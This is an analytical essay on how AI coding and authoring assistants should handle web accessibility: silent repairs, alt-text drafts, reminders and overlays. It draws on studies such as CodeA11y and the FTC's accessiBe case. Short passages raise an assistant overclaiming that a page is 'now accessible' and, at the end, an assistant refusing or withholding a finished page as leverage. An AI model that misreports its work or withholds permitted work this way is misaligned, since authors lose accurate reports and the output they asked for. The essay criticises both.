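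The problem with the photos is easy to find but hard to fix. The assistant can read the prices on the chalkboard, but they may be from last summer, and the baker may be using the picture only for atmosphere. If so, the alt text shouldn't present them as current. It's worth asking the baker about this anyway, because old prices would mislead sighted customers too. The photo of the woman with the loaf is harder, since the image doesn't show that she is Maria or that she owns the shop. If the baker wrote "put Maria's picture next to our story", the assistant has enough information to write the alt text. Otherwise it has to ask, or offer a draft and explain what might be missing.

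The official explanation also covers when to raise such questions. A tool can mark faults quietly for the author to deal with later, raise them at a set point such as saving or publishing, or interrupt the author at once with a message they must answer. W3C prefers the first two and suggests keeping the third for when the author is about to lose the chance to fix a serious problem. An assistant that follows this advice would build the whole page, then ask about Maria and the prices together before the baker publishes it. But W3C acknowledges that by then the author may not have the time or inclination to answer.

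### Updating the standard for generative AI

W3C closed the group responsible for ATAG on 15 December 2015, less than three months after version 2.0 came out, according to W3C's *Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines Working Group*. In September 2025 a new Community Group started to explore an update. Its aims include developing requirements for AI tools that produce accessible content, according to W3C's *Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines Community Group*. W3C hosts such groups but doesn't endorse their work, so their proposals have no official standing.

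The draft minutes of a March meeting, W3C's *ATAG CG Meeting* (2026), show that the group wants to make small clarifications to ATAG 2.0 that don't change what a tool must do, such as updating the references to WCAG and mentioning language models. Larger changes would wait for a version 3.0.

One member wanted the introduction to clarify the line between author and content when the author doesn't fully control what the tool generates. Another asked whether people remain responsible for AI output. The group's chair, Wendy Reid, said they do, but that the tool must also help them generate accessible content. Her answer matches the 2015 division of work but doesn't settle who should have noticed the caramel.

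Reid also questioned the growing practice of giving agents files of accessibility instructions, asking, "Why isn't it at the agent level?" In experiments by Suh and colleagues, telling models to follow WCAG didn't reliably improve their code, which supports Reid's objection. The members also discussed an accessibility benchmark for AI and a requirement that tools explain their decisions, though one member considered that requirement too prescriptive for ATAG.

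On 5 June 2026 Reid told the group that W3C had begun consulting on a charter for a new Working Group, the kind that can write an official standard. In a notice later that month, W3C (2026) described the plan as reviving "a long-dormant group" and expected the consultation to end on 3 July, before a formal review by W3C's members. Meanwhile the Community Group was reviewing ATAG 2.0 one principle at a time to see what AI had changed. According to W3C's *Authoring Tools Accessibility Guidelines CG Meeting* (2026), it was still discussing keyboard access and time limits in Part A, and hadn't yet reached the rules in Part B about what the tool and the author each supply.

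## Silent repair

ATAG allows a tool to fix some faults in a page's code without telling anyone. That seems harmless for the baker's order form, because connecting a label doesn't change how it looks. How much the silence matters depends on whether the assistant is writing a new page, changing a page someone else wrote, or altering a live page for its visitors.

An assistant that writes the bakery page from scratch doesn't need to mention that it connected the form's labels, because there was no earlier version to repair and the baker has no reason to expect a broken form. It does need to tell the baker about anything that states a fact or that a reasonable baker might want done differently. One line can cover the chalkboard: "I wrote a description of the price board for people who can't see it, so please check the prices."

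When an assistant changes someone else's page without telling them, any fault it introduces can be harder to find. Suppose the baker's nephew built the order form around a clickable `<div>` that runs a script to send the order. An assistant asked only to update the opening hours replaces the `<div>` with a proper `<button>`. Inside a form, a `<button>` also submits the form unless the code prevents it, so the bakery may start receiving every order twice. Unless the assistant mentioned the swap, the nephew could spend an evening searching for the fault in a part of the page that nobody asked to change.

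Software can also alter the page in each visitor's browser without changing the baker's files. The baker can't find these repairs by opening the files, and a customer who hears a description can't tell that software wrote it a moment ago, so both the baker and the customers have to be told.

### The CodeA11y trial

The best experiment on repairing code for people who don't ask is the trial of CodeA11y, an extension to GitHub Copilot. Mowar and colleagues built it after the first 16 developers they studied never mentioned accessibility. It has three parts, all running on GPT-4o. The first answers the developer's request with accessible code. The second reads an accessibility checker's log and suggests fixes for whatever the developer is discussing. The third shows a one-line reminder when the developer has to finish something by hand, such as replacing a placeholder description.

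The researchers recruited 20 new developers, mostly unfamiliar with accessibility standards, and gave them the four tasks from the earlier study. Each developer used ordinary Copilot on one website and CodeA11y on another, so ten people did each task with each tool. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers renamed CodeA11y "Codally" and described it as a general assistant for editing websites. They graded the results on the same 0-to-2 scale as before.

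| Task | Mean with Copilot | Mean with CodeA11y | People scoring 0, Copilot | People scoring 0, CodeA11y | Two-sided p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form labels and keyboard use | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Button contrast | 0.7 | 1.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Alt text | 0.1 | 0.7 | 9 | 6 | 0.07 |
| Link descriptions | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |

The means come from Mowar and colleagues. The counts follow from the reported means and standard deviations, because with ten people and three possible scores, only one set of scores fits each mean and standard deviation. The p values were recalculated and differ from the published ones.

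Mowar and colleagues give t = 1.9 for alt text and call it significant, with p below 0.05. They also give t = 1.9 for links, with p = 0.09. Two groups of ten can't produce the same t and such different p values. For groups of this size,

t = (difference in means) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 10)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. For alt text this is 0.6 / √((0.95² + 0.32²) / 10), which is indeed 1.9. For links it is 0.3 / √((0² + 0.67²) / 10), or 1.4, so the printed 1.9 looks like a slip.

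The published p values also match a one-sided test, which counts only differences in CodeA11y's favour. With groups this small, t must reach 1.73 to be significant at the usual 5% level on a one-sided test, and 2.10 on a two-sided test. The result for form labels (t = 2.63) is significant on both tests, but those for contrast (1.78) and alt text (1.9) are significant only on the one-sided test.

A one-sided test is hard to justify here because a result in the other direction would matter. Suh and colleagues found that accessibility instructions sometimes made code worse. A strict correction for running four tests at once would also require p below 0.0125, which even the result for form labels narrowly misses at 0.017. All four averages moved the same way, so CodeA11y probably did help, but the trial is too small to establish how much it helped with contrast or alt text.

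### What the developers noticed

Participants seem to have noticed little difference between CodeA11y and Copilot. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction was 5.15 for CodeA11y and 4.95 for Copilot, and ease of use was 5.8 and 5.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, and 16 of the 20 participants had no preference. When asked whether either tool had introduced a new coding practice, only four mentioned accessibility.

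Mowar and colleagues treat this as a sign that CodeA11y improved code "silently", but it would be more accurate to say that the tool disclosed its repairs and most people ignored the disclosures. It was instructed to act as an accessibility coach and link to further reading, and its reminders popped up on the screen. One participant remembered the tool suggesting alt text and added, "But I don't think I implemented that."

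Some participants deleted CodeA11y's accessibility improvements while adjusting how a component looked. Half of those who used it for the image task still wrote uninformative alt text. The first eight participants had floating reminders, which the code editor dismissed so quickly that some people missed them. The researchers then switched to dialog boxes that stay open until someone closes them. People read these at first but later closed them straight away. Average scores for alt text and form labels were higher with the dialog boxes, but the groups were too small for a proper comparison.

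The reminders may have prevented empty `alt` attributes, which make screen readers skip an image, because nobody using CodeA11y submitted one.

Every CodeA11y user got both the accessible code and the reminders, so the trial can't separate their effects. Eight of ten users did at least passably on form labels and nine of ten on contrast, both of which a model can finish alone. Only four of ten did so on alt text, which required some work from a person. These scores are consistent with the generated code providing most of the benefit, but alt text was also the hardest task. Separating the effects would require groups that had only the accessible code or only the reminders.

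### Accessibility instructions that cost features

CodeA11y changed small pieces of code while a developer supervised, whereas Huq and colleagues tested agents that built whole websites unsupervised. They had agents rebuild 24 of their 90 sites, eight from each project, with a "Skill", which is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when its task matches the file's description. GitHub has thousands of Skills for web accessibility. They chose a general one for auditing accessibility and a narrower one with scripts for checking contrast, then edited both so that agents would use them, without being asked, after building a site. The prompts for the sites stayed the same.

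| | No file | General file | Contrast file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with low contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional tests passed | 97.44% | 78.43% | 94.27% |
| Runs that tested accessibility | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

Both files made the sites more accessible on average, though no site became fully accessible. With the general file, 19 sites improved and five got worse, four of them course catalogues. The three blind testers reported 32 problems on the sites built with the general file and 38 on the matching sites built without it, a modest gain. One tester found more problems on the new meal planner than on the old one.

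The loss of function is harder to accept. With the general file, correctness fell by 19 points overall and by more than 30 on the meal planners, from 93.06 to 62.50. The averages fit a few broken sites better than small faults in every site. For example, seven perfect travel journals and one complete failure would give the reported average of 87.50, and five perfect meal planners and three complete failures would give 62.50, though other combinations are possible. If some sites did fail completely, the accessibility scores may be too high, because a checker can't find faults in a menu that never opens.

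Chance probably explains little of the general file's 19-point average loss over 24 sites. When Huq and colleagues ran the same configuration three times, the best and worst correctness scores differed by about seven points on average. That variation makes the contrast file's 3.17-point loss uncertain.

For the baker, no improvement in contrast makes up for an order form that doesn't send orders. If the agent didn't mention the accessibility file, the baker would have no idea that it was connected to the failure. But telling the baker wouldn't fix the form, so the agent also has to repeat its ordinary tests after making accessibility changes, as Huq and colleagues recommend.

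The general file also led several agents to write longer ARIA labels, and some of these created a new barrier. Suppose a meal planner has seven buttons that all read "Edit". Someone who asks a screen reader for a list of buttons hears "Edit" seven times. An agent that wants to help might write:

`<button aria-label="Change Tuesday's dinner">Edit</button>`

The screen-reader user now knows what the button does, but a voice user who says "Click Edit" has the same trouble as with the baker's order button. Keeping the visible word at the front works for both:

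`<button aria-label="Edit Tuesday's dinner">Edit</button>`

An agent that ran its checker again after the repair could have caught the mistake.

### Repairing code that someone else wrote

Existing websites are harder because one component may appear in dozens of places. In *A11YRepair*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three general-purpose repair agents 250 accessibility faults from five real projects. The best agent fixed 31.52% of the faults and introduced five new problems when it received the full list for each page. When it received the faults one at a time, it fixed 72.65% but introduced 41 new problems. In one case, an agent named two icons in the file that defines them, then named a third by adding an ARIA label where the page uses the icons. The fixes clashed, and the names no longer matched the visible words that someone using voice control would say.

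Huang and colleagues' own system, A11YRepair, groups faults that share a cause and repairs them together. It fixed 76.8% of 8,886 faults across 60 projects, for about two cents each. An automated checker counted the fixes, so the result doesn't show whether the new descriptions make sense.

In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026), Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues had the Kimi K2.5 model repair 331 pages, which cut the average number of detected faults from 3.98 to 1.7. Fewer than 26% of the repairs removed every fault, and about 30% changed the structure of the page. The model never saw the pages' scripts or style sheets, which must have made colours hard to judge. A structural change can be a correct repair, such as turning a `<div>` into a `<button>`, but it can also break the nephew's script, so whoever maintains the page should know about it.

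Open-source projects already have a good way of telling people about repairs. A contributor submits a *pull request*, which shows the maintainers every proposed change and lets them accept or reject it. Projects from Google, Microsoft, IBM and others have accepted repairs from A11YRepair this way.

Maintainers do refuse changes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examines the discussions of 306 pull requests to find out why developers rejected code fixes by AI agents. The most common reason was that the fix had become less relevant, for instance because someone else had already solved the problem. Faulty implementation came second. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), based on more than 33,000 pull requests, lists unwanted features among the causes of failure. Neither result concerns accessibility, but an assistant that repairs code silently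 removes the step at which maintainers catch faulty and unwanted changes.

The baker can't read a pull request, but a plain list of what changed, with a way to undo each item, would serve the same purpose.

### Overlays and the accessiBe case

An *accessibility overlay* is a script that a site owner adds to a website to alter each page as it loads. It may add alt text, change colours or offer a menu of display settings. It does not change the underlying files.

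The best-documented example is accessiBe's accessWidget. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, the company promised that adding "one line of code" would immediately satisfy 30% of WCAG's requirements, and that AI would take care of the other 70% within 48 hours. The software would then rescan the site every 24 hours. The standard plan cost $490 a year for a site of under 1,000 pages, a tempting price for a baker who had just received a quote from a human specialist.

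The FTC alleged that these claims were false, misleading or unsupported. Its complaint includes a picture of steak with the alt text "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". On other sites with the widget, a screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button, read the word "text" where a mortgage form showed a 20% down payment, and reported that a menu's dessert tab was selected while the page listed appetizers. Blind visitors to an online bookshop could not access its featured titles. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they checked by hand, and that the company had paid for reviews that looked independent, including one for $1,900.

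The FTC announced a proposed settlement in January 2025 and made it final in April. The company had to pay $1 million, and it may not claim that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. The order doesn't ban overlays, and no court ruled on the allegations because the case was settled.

accessiBe disputes the FTC's allegations. In its statement *Making the internet more accessible for everyone*, the company says it settled without admitting anything, to avoid a long legal process. It argues that the FTC relied on outdated information from 2019 to 2022 and possibly on flawed testing, and that outside experts couldn't reproduce many of the alleged errors. Websites change, so experts could fail to reproduce errors that were real at the time. The statement doesn't address the allegation about the company's own testers.

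It also says that no customer has lost a court case because the widget failed to support their site's accessibility, but this leaves out anyone who paid to settle. And it points to tens of thousands of satisfied customers, but these are website owners, who can be satisfied with a widget that blind visitors to their sites can't stand.

Hartman and Gorichanaz (2026), in *Future Imperfect?*, built two websites with deliberate WCAG faults and tried three AI overlays on them. The overlays corrected some simpler faults, such as missing alt text and form labels, but many severe ones remained, even on pages that an overlay rated "100% compliant".

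Disabled users are mostly unimpressed. UW CREATE's *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible* (2024) summarises a survey and interviews that Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara conducted with blind and low-vision people. Of 34 people who rated an overlay's effectiveness, 16 chose "not at all effective", eight "not very", seven "somewhat" and three "very". Of the respondents, 42% had stopped using websites with overlays, most often because the site had become less accessible. Some overlays' screen-reader modes clashed with the screen reader the person was already using. People could stop using a shop's website, but they still needed their utility company's. A few liked being able to change the text size or contrast.

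The survey may undercount the successes. When an overlay supplies a correct label, the visitor fills in the form and has no reason to credit the overlay, but a widget that interrupts a screen reader is easy to notice. Even so, an overlay that drives away some of the people it is meant to help has to do a lot of unnoticed good to make up for it.

Software can also help readers without changing the page. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) describes AskEase, an assistant that gives screen-reader users step-by-step guidance and leaves the original interface alone. AskEase can't supply facts that only the baker knows, but the reader chooses to use it and knows that the guidance comes from software rather than from the baker.

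The overlay evidence applies to AI assistants only to the extent that they work like overlays. An assistant that writes the bakery page can edit the code and ask what the chalkboard photo is for, while an overlay has to guess from the finished page. The failures with labels and menus are therefore weak evidence against repair by an assistant. The steak described as bread is stronger evidence, because an assistant that guesses about a photo without asking can make the same mistake.

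An assistant can also make the same promise of full compliance. If it fixes what a checker reports and then announces that "the page is now accessible", the baker will reasonably stop worrying about it. The assistant would be more honest if it said which faults it fixed and that nobody has tried the page with a screen reader.

### Should authors have to know?

Critics of silent repair worry that it keeps authors ignorant. The baker gets an accessible page without learning what made it accessible, then makes next month's newsletter in a program that doesn't fix accessibility problems. Mowar and colleagues don't regard their own tool as a substitute for awareness and education.

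One argument for silent repair is that education has achieved little. Mowar and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which webmasters generally wanted accessible pages but blamed a lack of time, training and support, inadequate tools and confusing guidelines. A 2020 survey of 77 technology professionals got very similar answers. Most popular home pages still fail basic accessibility checks. A good default in a coding assistant would help the customers of people who never attend a training course.

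That is a strong reason to make the repair, but not to hide it. If the assistant connects the labels and tells the baker, the same customers can use the form. Silent repair would help more readers only if telling authors led them to undo the repairs or switch to another assistant. Nobody seems to have tested this by making identical repairs with and without a notice. The CodeA11y trial is somewhat reassuring, since people were about as satisfied with a tool that coached and reminded them as with one that didn't. Some people deleted the coaching tool's improvements, but apparently without knowing what they were deleting, which a clearer notice might have prevented.

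Disclosure may not teach people much, which weakens the argument that silent repair keeps them ignorant. CodeA11y explained accessibility in its answers and interrupted people with reminders, but only four in 20 mentioned the subject afterwards. The trial lasted one session and didn't measure whether anyone later wrote better code without the tool. A line at the end of a chat will probably teach the average baker even less.

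A better reason to tell authors is that someone has to maintain the repairs. Suppose the assistant silently writes the chalkboard's prices into the alt text, correctly listing rye at £4.50. The baker later raises the price to £4.80 and uploads a new photo under the same file name. Sighted customers see the new price, but blind customers still hear £4.50 because the baker doesn't know there is a description to update.

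A form label doesn't go out of date like that, so the baker can live without hearing about it. The person who next edits the code is another matter, given how readily developers delete tags whose purpose they don't know. A comment in the file would reach the nephew at the right moment:

`<!-- Screen readers announce this label. Keep it with the date field. -->`

The baker needs a different message that uses ordinary words and covers only the part that will need attention: "Blind customers hear a written version of your price board. If you send me the new prices when they change, I'll update it."

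## Prompting the author

Only the baker knows this week's prices and why the page has a photo of a woman with a loaf. An assistant has to prompt the baker for facts like these. The kind of prompt affects how much work the baker has to do and what customers get if the baker doesn't respond.

| Prompt | Bakery example | What the baker has to do | What blind customers get if the baker ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
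| Question before the work | "What should a customer learn from this photo?" | Answer in a sentence, before seeing a page | Whatever the assistant can work out alone |
| Reminder after the work | "Two photos still have no description" | Write the descriptions, or ask for help | Nothing |
| Draft for approval | "I've described the board as 'Rye £4.50'. Is that right?" | Compare the draft with the photo | An unchecked description, or nothing if the assistant waits |

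A question takes some thought to answer, but the answer can still change the page. A baker who says the chalkboard is on the page to show prices may be happy to have them typed out for everyone. A reminder leaves the writing to the baker, who by then wants to publish and get back to work. A draft takes the least effort because the baker can just say "yes", but the assistant can't tell whether the baker read it first.

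### Twelve authors and a prefilled box

Mack, Cutrell and colleagues ran the main experiment on drafts in *Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring* (2021). They recruited 12 Microsoft employees, half of whom had written alt text before, and asked each for a PowerPoint slide deck they had made. Most of the images came from these decks, so the participants usually knew what the images were for.

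The authors first described images in an empty box, then in a box that already held PowerPoint's automatic description, which they could edit. The researchers compared two images per author, a photo of someone drinking coffee and a non-photographic image such as a chart or screenshot. They scored each description from 1 (irrelevant or inaccurate) to 4 (almost everything described). Descriptions written in the empty box averaged 2.96, and those that started from the automatic description averaged 2.38.

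Starting from an empty box, one author described the coffee photo as a young woman with dark curly hair and glasses at a coffee table, with an espresso cup in one hand and her head leaning on the other. PowerPoint's draft for the photo was "A person sitting on a table". When the same author later started from that draft, they wrote "A young female person sitting on a table, smiling at the camera", keeping the software's mistake of putting her on the table instead of at it.

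Mack and colleagues report the test result as "Z = 55", which can't be a Z score from 24 pairs. But 55 is the rank sum this test produces when ten pairs differ, all in the same direction (1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55). That matches their remark that the draft never improved a description. So the draft probably lowered the scores of ten of the 24 images and didn't change the other 14. The averages imply a total loss of 14 points, or about 1.4 for each of the ten images. Each author contributed two images, so the losses could have come from as few as five people.

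The likely cause is *anchoring*, in which people's answers shift towards the first one they see. One author said the drafts were single sentences, so there was "no expectation to make them anything more than that". Another wrote more vaguely because the draft was vague.

The choice of images can't explain the drop, because each pair of descriptions was for the same image. The order of the tasks might explain it, since the empty box always came first and someone who has just described a photo carefully may not bother to do it again. But practice could also have improved the second attempt, in which case drafts do more harm than the experiment measured.

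Boredom might explain a shorter description, but the mention of a woman on the table came from the draft. There is also some evidence that the authors weren't bored. They later described the same two images using two new designs, which did worse than the ordinary PowerPoint box on only three of the 24 images. However, the new designs gave authors extra help, which could have hidden the effects of boredom. A better experiment would have given half the authors the draft first.

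The scoring also favours detail, which not every reader wants. When screen-reader users ranked descriptions of the coffee photo, three preferred a long version and two preferred one of about a dozen words. Some of the points were therefore lost for leaving out details that some readers would happily skip, though wrong details help none of them.

### What authors accept and readers reject

Mack and colleagues also interviewed six screen-reader users at Microsoft. All six rejected the description "a person sitting on a table" because the person in the photo isn't on the table. Eight of the 11 authors who judged the same description accepted it.

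The readers had several descriptions of the photo to compare, which probably helped them notice the mistake. On a real slide they would have had only one.

Another author accepted "A large crowd of people" for a photo of a festival crowd dressed in white and red, even though the author's own description had mentioned the clothes. Some authors said that their "bar was pretty low" for automatic text, or that they expected only the basics. They seem to have judged the text by what they expected of software, when it would have been more useful to judge whether it gave readers what they needed.

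An assistant should therefore ask for approval in a way that gives the baker a reason to check, such as "Someone who can't see the board will go by these prices. Are they all current?" If it asks only "Is this description OK?", the baker may judge the assistant's effort instead of checking the prices.

Authors and readers also disagreed about what belongs in a description. Half of the readers said it must explain the image's purpose in the presentation. Only two authors, both experienced, said their wording would depend on the broader message. One reader was tired of hearing about colours, and another would rather skip a company logo that appears on every slide.

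*Beyond Alt Text* (2025), a post by the American Foundation for the Blind, argues that AI should suggest descriptions and point out missing ones, but leave people as the final authors. This division of work is reasonable if people do some of the writing, but in the PowerPoint experiment, having a person approve the text was a weak safeguard.

Asking authors to rate a draft can make them less likely to fix it. Mack and colleagues tried thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which most authors liked. Two authors said the buttons would make them more likely to correct a bad description, but two others said the opposite, because they would expect the system to fix whatever they reported. If the baker gives a description a thumbs-down, the assistant should ask what's wrong with it.

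### Suggestions in place of a draft

The two new designs had suggestions for what authors should include. For a photo, these were the subject, the action, the setting and anything else a reader should take away. For a chart or screenshot, they were the type of image, the key information and the main point. One design listed the suggestions above a single box, and the other had a separate box for each.

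The new designs produced a better description than the ordinary PowerPoint box for 12 of the 24 images, an equally good one for nine, and a worse one for three. However, this count appears to compare the better of two new descriptions with one old one. With two chances per image, the new designs would win at least twice as often as the old one even if all three designs were equally good. They won four times as often, which is encouraging but could be luck, since only 15 images weren't ties. The paper also shows the ordinary box with a draft already in it, so the suggestions may have beaten only a prefilled box, not an empty one.

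The researchers scored the separate boxes highest overall, but some authors found them slow and tedious, and the combined answers tended to be repetitive or fragmented. When readers ranked the descriptions of three images, they preferred text written with the simple list for two of them. Four of the five authors who preferred the list had written alt text before, while the four who preferred separate boxes had little or no experience. The baker would probably be in the second group, but a chat assistant can ask the questions one at a time and write the sentence itself, so the baker doesn't have to fill in either form.

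### Whether better drafts solve the problem

PowerPoint's automatic descriptions in 2021 were often poor, and the authors knew it. Later studies used much better models. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026), Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues asked 12 staff from university disability offices to describe figures from research papers on human-computer interaction (HCI). Each person described four figures unaided, then four from another paper with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Eleven people with HCI training then rated a selection of the descriptions out of 5, without being told how the staff had written them.

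| Rating | Unaided | With ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 3.73 | 4.27 |
| Completeness | 3.80 | 4.41 |
| Clarity | 3.60 | 4.24 |
| Effectiveness | 3.17 | 4.15 |
| Descriptiveness | 3.16 | 4.15 |

This is the opposite of the PowerPoint result, and the help also saved time. Everyone finished four figures within 20 minutes with ChatGPT, but without it they all used the full 50 minutes and two people didn't finish.

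The comparison has weaknesses. Writers always did the unaided task first, so practice may have improved their second set of descriptions. For each figure, the researchers picked the most consistent of three descriptions written each way, so the ratings don't reflect a typical attempt. The reported test statistics are possible only if the test treated all 132 ratings as independent, but they came from 11 people, so the differences look more certain than they are. The benefit disappeared for figures of medium complexity, where the unaided text scored slightly higher on accuracy (4.43 against 4.27). No panel of screen-reader users judged the descriptions.

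The staff did little to improve what ChatGPT gave them. About 65% of their requests just asked for alt text, and fewer than 10% tried to improve an answer. One person relied on a single request for all the figures. Another said that ChatGPT had described some images so well that "I did not feel like adding my own stuff". One rater noticed that a description put every device in a classroom diagram at the centre of its group of tables, though some were at the ends. The rater thought this was an AI mistake that a person should have caught.

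The two experiments probably disagree because the PowerPoint authors knew their slides better than the captioning software did, whereas ChatGPT often understood the figures better than the disability staff, who rated their own knowledge of HCI at about 2 out of 5. The baker is in both positions, since the assistant is better at wording a description but the baker knows who Maria is and what rye costs.

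Features added to a draft can also prompt authors to do more than approve it. *FigurA11y* (Singh, Wang and Bragg, 2024) tested a tool for scientific figures with 14 authors. A basic version gave authors a draft, guidelines and information extracted from the paper. A fuller version added suggested snippets of text and questions that a reader might ask, with possible answers. With the fuller version, authors moved further from the draft without more effort on average. This suggests that the draft anchored them less, but a text that differs more from the draft isn't necessarily better. Both versions started from a draft, so the comparison can't show how authors would have done with an empty box.

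Another approach is to give the model more context before it writes. Droutsas, Spyridonis and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging human insight and automation*, trained two models on descriptions that people had written with five facts in mind: the image's type, function and intended message, and the page's topic and purpose. People rated the output higher than that of a model trained without this context. The experiment didn't measure whether authors check the drafts.

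Nobody seems to have used a current model to repeat the comparison between an empty box and a draft, so the size of the anchoring effect today is unknown. People clearly kept accepting drafts after captions improved on the poor ones of 2021. This habit does less damage when the drafts are good, and current models are well ahead of GPT-4o. But a good draft gives the baker less reason to look closely, and a wrong price like "rye £9.50" reads as smoothly as the right one.

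### Reminders on social platforms

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to write descriptions, whereas people on social platforms are busy with something else. Gleason, Carrington and colleagues (2019), in *It's almost like they're trying to hide it*, collected 1.09 million tweets with images in June 2018 and found alt text on 1,144 of them, or 0.1%. At the time, Twitter offered a place to write a description only to people who had found a setting and switched it on.

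People who had found the setting wrote good descriptions but often left them out. They described about half of their photos, not counting automated accounts, and the researchers rated 83% of a sample of these descriptions good or great. Of 20 users interviewed, 12 meant to describe every image, but one of them checked and found descriptions on only five of the last ten. People usually missed one because they were in a hurry or were posting several tweets in a row. Some weren't sure what to write.

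The button for adding a description helped some users. Four said they relied on Twitter's interface to remind them, and one of these thought it got her to describe every photo. Another user said the word "description" sounded optional and didn't bring blind readers to mind.

In 2022 Twitter added a reminder that appeared when someone was about to post an image without alt text. Digital Trends reported that users could skip it by choosing "not this time". It was off by default, which TechRadar's *Twitter is improving its accessibility features* called backward. The announcement included no figures, and there seems to be no published measurement of the reminder's effect. Even a good result would have been hard to interpret, because people who switch on such a reminder already care about alt text.

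Users of newer platforms describe their images much more often than Twitter users did in 2018, though it isn't clear how much of this is due to reminders. Digital Seams' *Image descriptions on Bluesky* (2025) reports that 19.9% of image posts had descriptions in a week of July 2025. Bluesky shows everyone the option to add alt text and has an optional setting that requires it. But its users differ from Twitter's, and the two counts are seven years apart.

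Mastodon has a similar rate. In *Analyzing image description usage in mastodon.social*, Rivera and Marmo found that 18.8% of 28,428 image posts from May 2024 had descriptions for every image. Two automated sources, a posting service called dlvr.it and a bot, made 7,145 of those posts, only one of which was described. Without them the rate is 25%. Reminders on the posting screen won't affect automated posts, which bypass that screen.

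Mastodon also has an optional warning for images without descriptions, which the Infosec.exchange wiki's *How to add image alt text to images* shows in the settings. There is no data on how many people use it or what they do when it appears. A platform or the developer of an AI assistant could test the effect of such a warning by showing it to a random half of users and comparing what the two groups post.

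Everyone in the PowerPoint experiment had to write a description, whereas even willing Twitter users left half of their photos without one. Readers might benefit more from a worse description of every photo than from good descriptions of only half.

For a rough comparison, count a missing description as a 1, the bottom of the four-point scale. A description written from scratch then adds 1.96 points and an edited draft adds 1.38. If authors fill in half of the empty boxes, the average gain per image is

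0.5 × 1.96 = 0.98

Drafts do better if authors use more than 71% of them (0.98 / 1.38), which seems easy to reach when using a draft takes one click. The calculation assumes that a bad description is never worse than none. That is roughly true for a photo of a croissant but false for a price list, so the calculation supports offering drafts for ordinary photos and getting the facts from the baker for anything customers will rely on.

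### Prompt fatigue

*Prompt fatigue* occurs when people see so many prompts that they start dismissing them without reading them. Developers did this with CodeA11y's dialog boxes within a single session.

Twitter doesn't seem to have published how often people chose "not this time". The closest figure is that users who were willing to describe their photos left half of them undescribed, even though Twitter showed them a button for adding a description each time. This isn't really a dismissal rate, because a button is easier to overlook than a pop-up and some people posted from other apps. But it suggests that a prompt that's always there becomes much less effective, even with people who agree with it.

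Dismissing prompts can be a sensible habit. Suppose the baker uploads 20 photos and gets a reminder for each, but only two need information from the baker. The other 18 are decorative or easy for the assistant to describe. Closing the reminder is right for those 18, but a baker who learns to close it automatically will miss the two that matter. Making the reminder larger or harder to close would annoy the baker without making more of the reminders necessary. It would be better for the assistant to handle the 18 itself and ask only about the other two.

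To decide which two, the assistant can check whether the answer would change what customers hear and whether the information is missing from both the conversation and the page. The chalkboard passes both tests. A photo of a croissant fails the first, because almost any answer leads to the same few words. If the caption already says "Maria, our owner", the assistant doesn't need to ask who she is.

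Timing matters too. The Twitter users mostly forgot when they were rushing to post, which is when a reminder before posting appears. An assistant can ask early and keep working on the page while the baker serves someone. If the baker doesn't answer, the assistant can mention the gap once when it hands over the page, but asking a third time would mostly teach the baker to ignore it.

### "What should a customer learn from this photo?"

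The author also has to be able to answer the prompt. PowerPoint prompted authors to say how they would describe the object and its context to someone who is blind. Some of the 12 authors still weren't sure where to begin, and two used the field for other things, such as crediting the photographer. An assistant that asks the baker to "provide alt text for image 3" gives even less help. The baker may not know the term, and someone who guesses will probably type a single word, such as "bread".

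"What should a customer learn from this photo?" avoids the jargon and asks for something that the assistant can't see in the picture. The possible answers lead to quite different results:

| The baker's answer | What the assistant can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| "That's Maria, she owns the place" | Write `alt="Maria, the owner, holding a sourdough loaf"` |
| "The prices" | Copy out the board, ask the baker to check the figures, and offer to put them on the page as text |
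| "Nothing, it just looks nice" | Mark it as decorative with `alt=""` |
| "That we only use organic flour" | Say so in the text of the page, because sighted customers can't see it in the photo either |

A request for alt text would probably miss the last two cases, where the photo doesn't need a description or a description isn't enough.

The assistant may need to ask the baker only one question. It already knows three of the five facts from Droutsas and colleagues, namely that the image is a photograph, that the page is about a bakery and that the page is meant to sell bread and cakes. It can usually infer the fourth, the photo's function, from the photo's place on the page. Often the only missing fact is the fifth, what the baker wants the photo to communicate.

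No experiment has tested this exact wording. The nearest evidence is the suggestion in the PowerPoint study to include what readers should take away, which was only one item on a list. A baker who has never thought about blind customers may also answer the question with a slogan, such as "That our bread is made with love", which doesn't help anyone choose a loaf. The assistant can still describe the loaf and leave the slogan to the baker's own text.

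Asking a baker about each cake in a catalogue of 40 would bring back the problems of fatigue. The assistant can instead ask once what the descriptions should include, and the baker might answer, "What it's called and how many it feeds." The assistant can then draft all 40 descriptions that way and list them beside the photos, starting with the cakes whose size it had to guess.

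## Refusal and compulsory fields

A baker who ignores every question about the photos can still publish the page. An assistant could prevent that by refusing. It could turn down the whole job because the photos have no descriptions, or build the page but withhold it until the baker says who the woman with the loaf is. It could also hand over the page and decline only one part of it.

Sometimes an assistant should decline part of a task simply to be honest. Suppose the baker writes, "Maria's photo will be maria.jpg, I'll upload it tonight." The assistant has only the file name, so writing `alt="Maria smiling behind the counter"` would be making things up. It should leave the description out and tell the baker why. The baker still gets a page, whereas holding back a finished page would use it as leverage.

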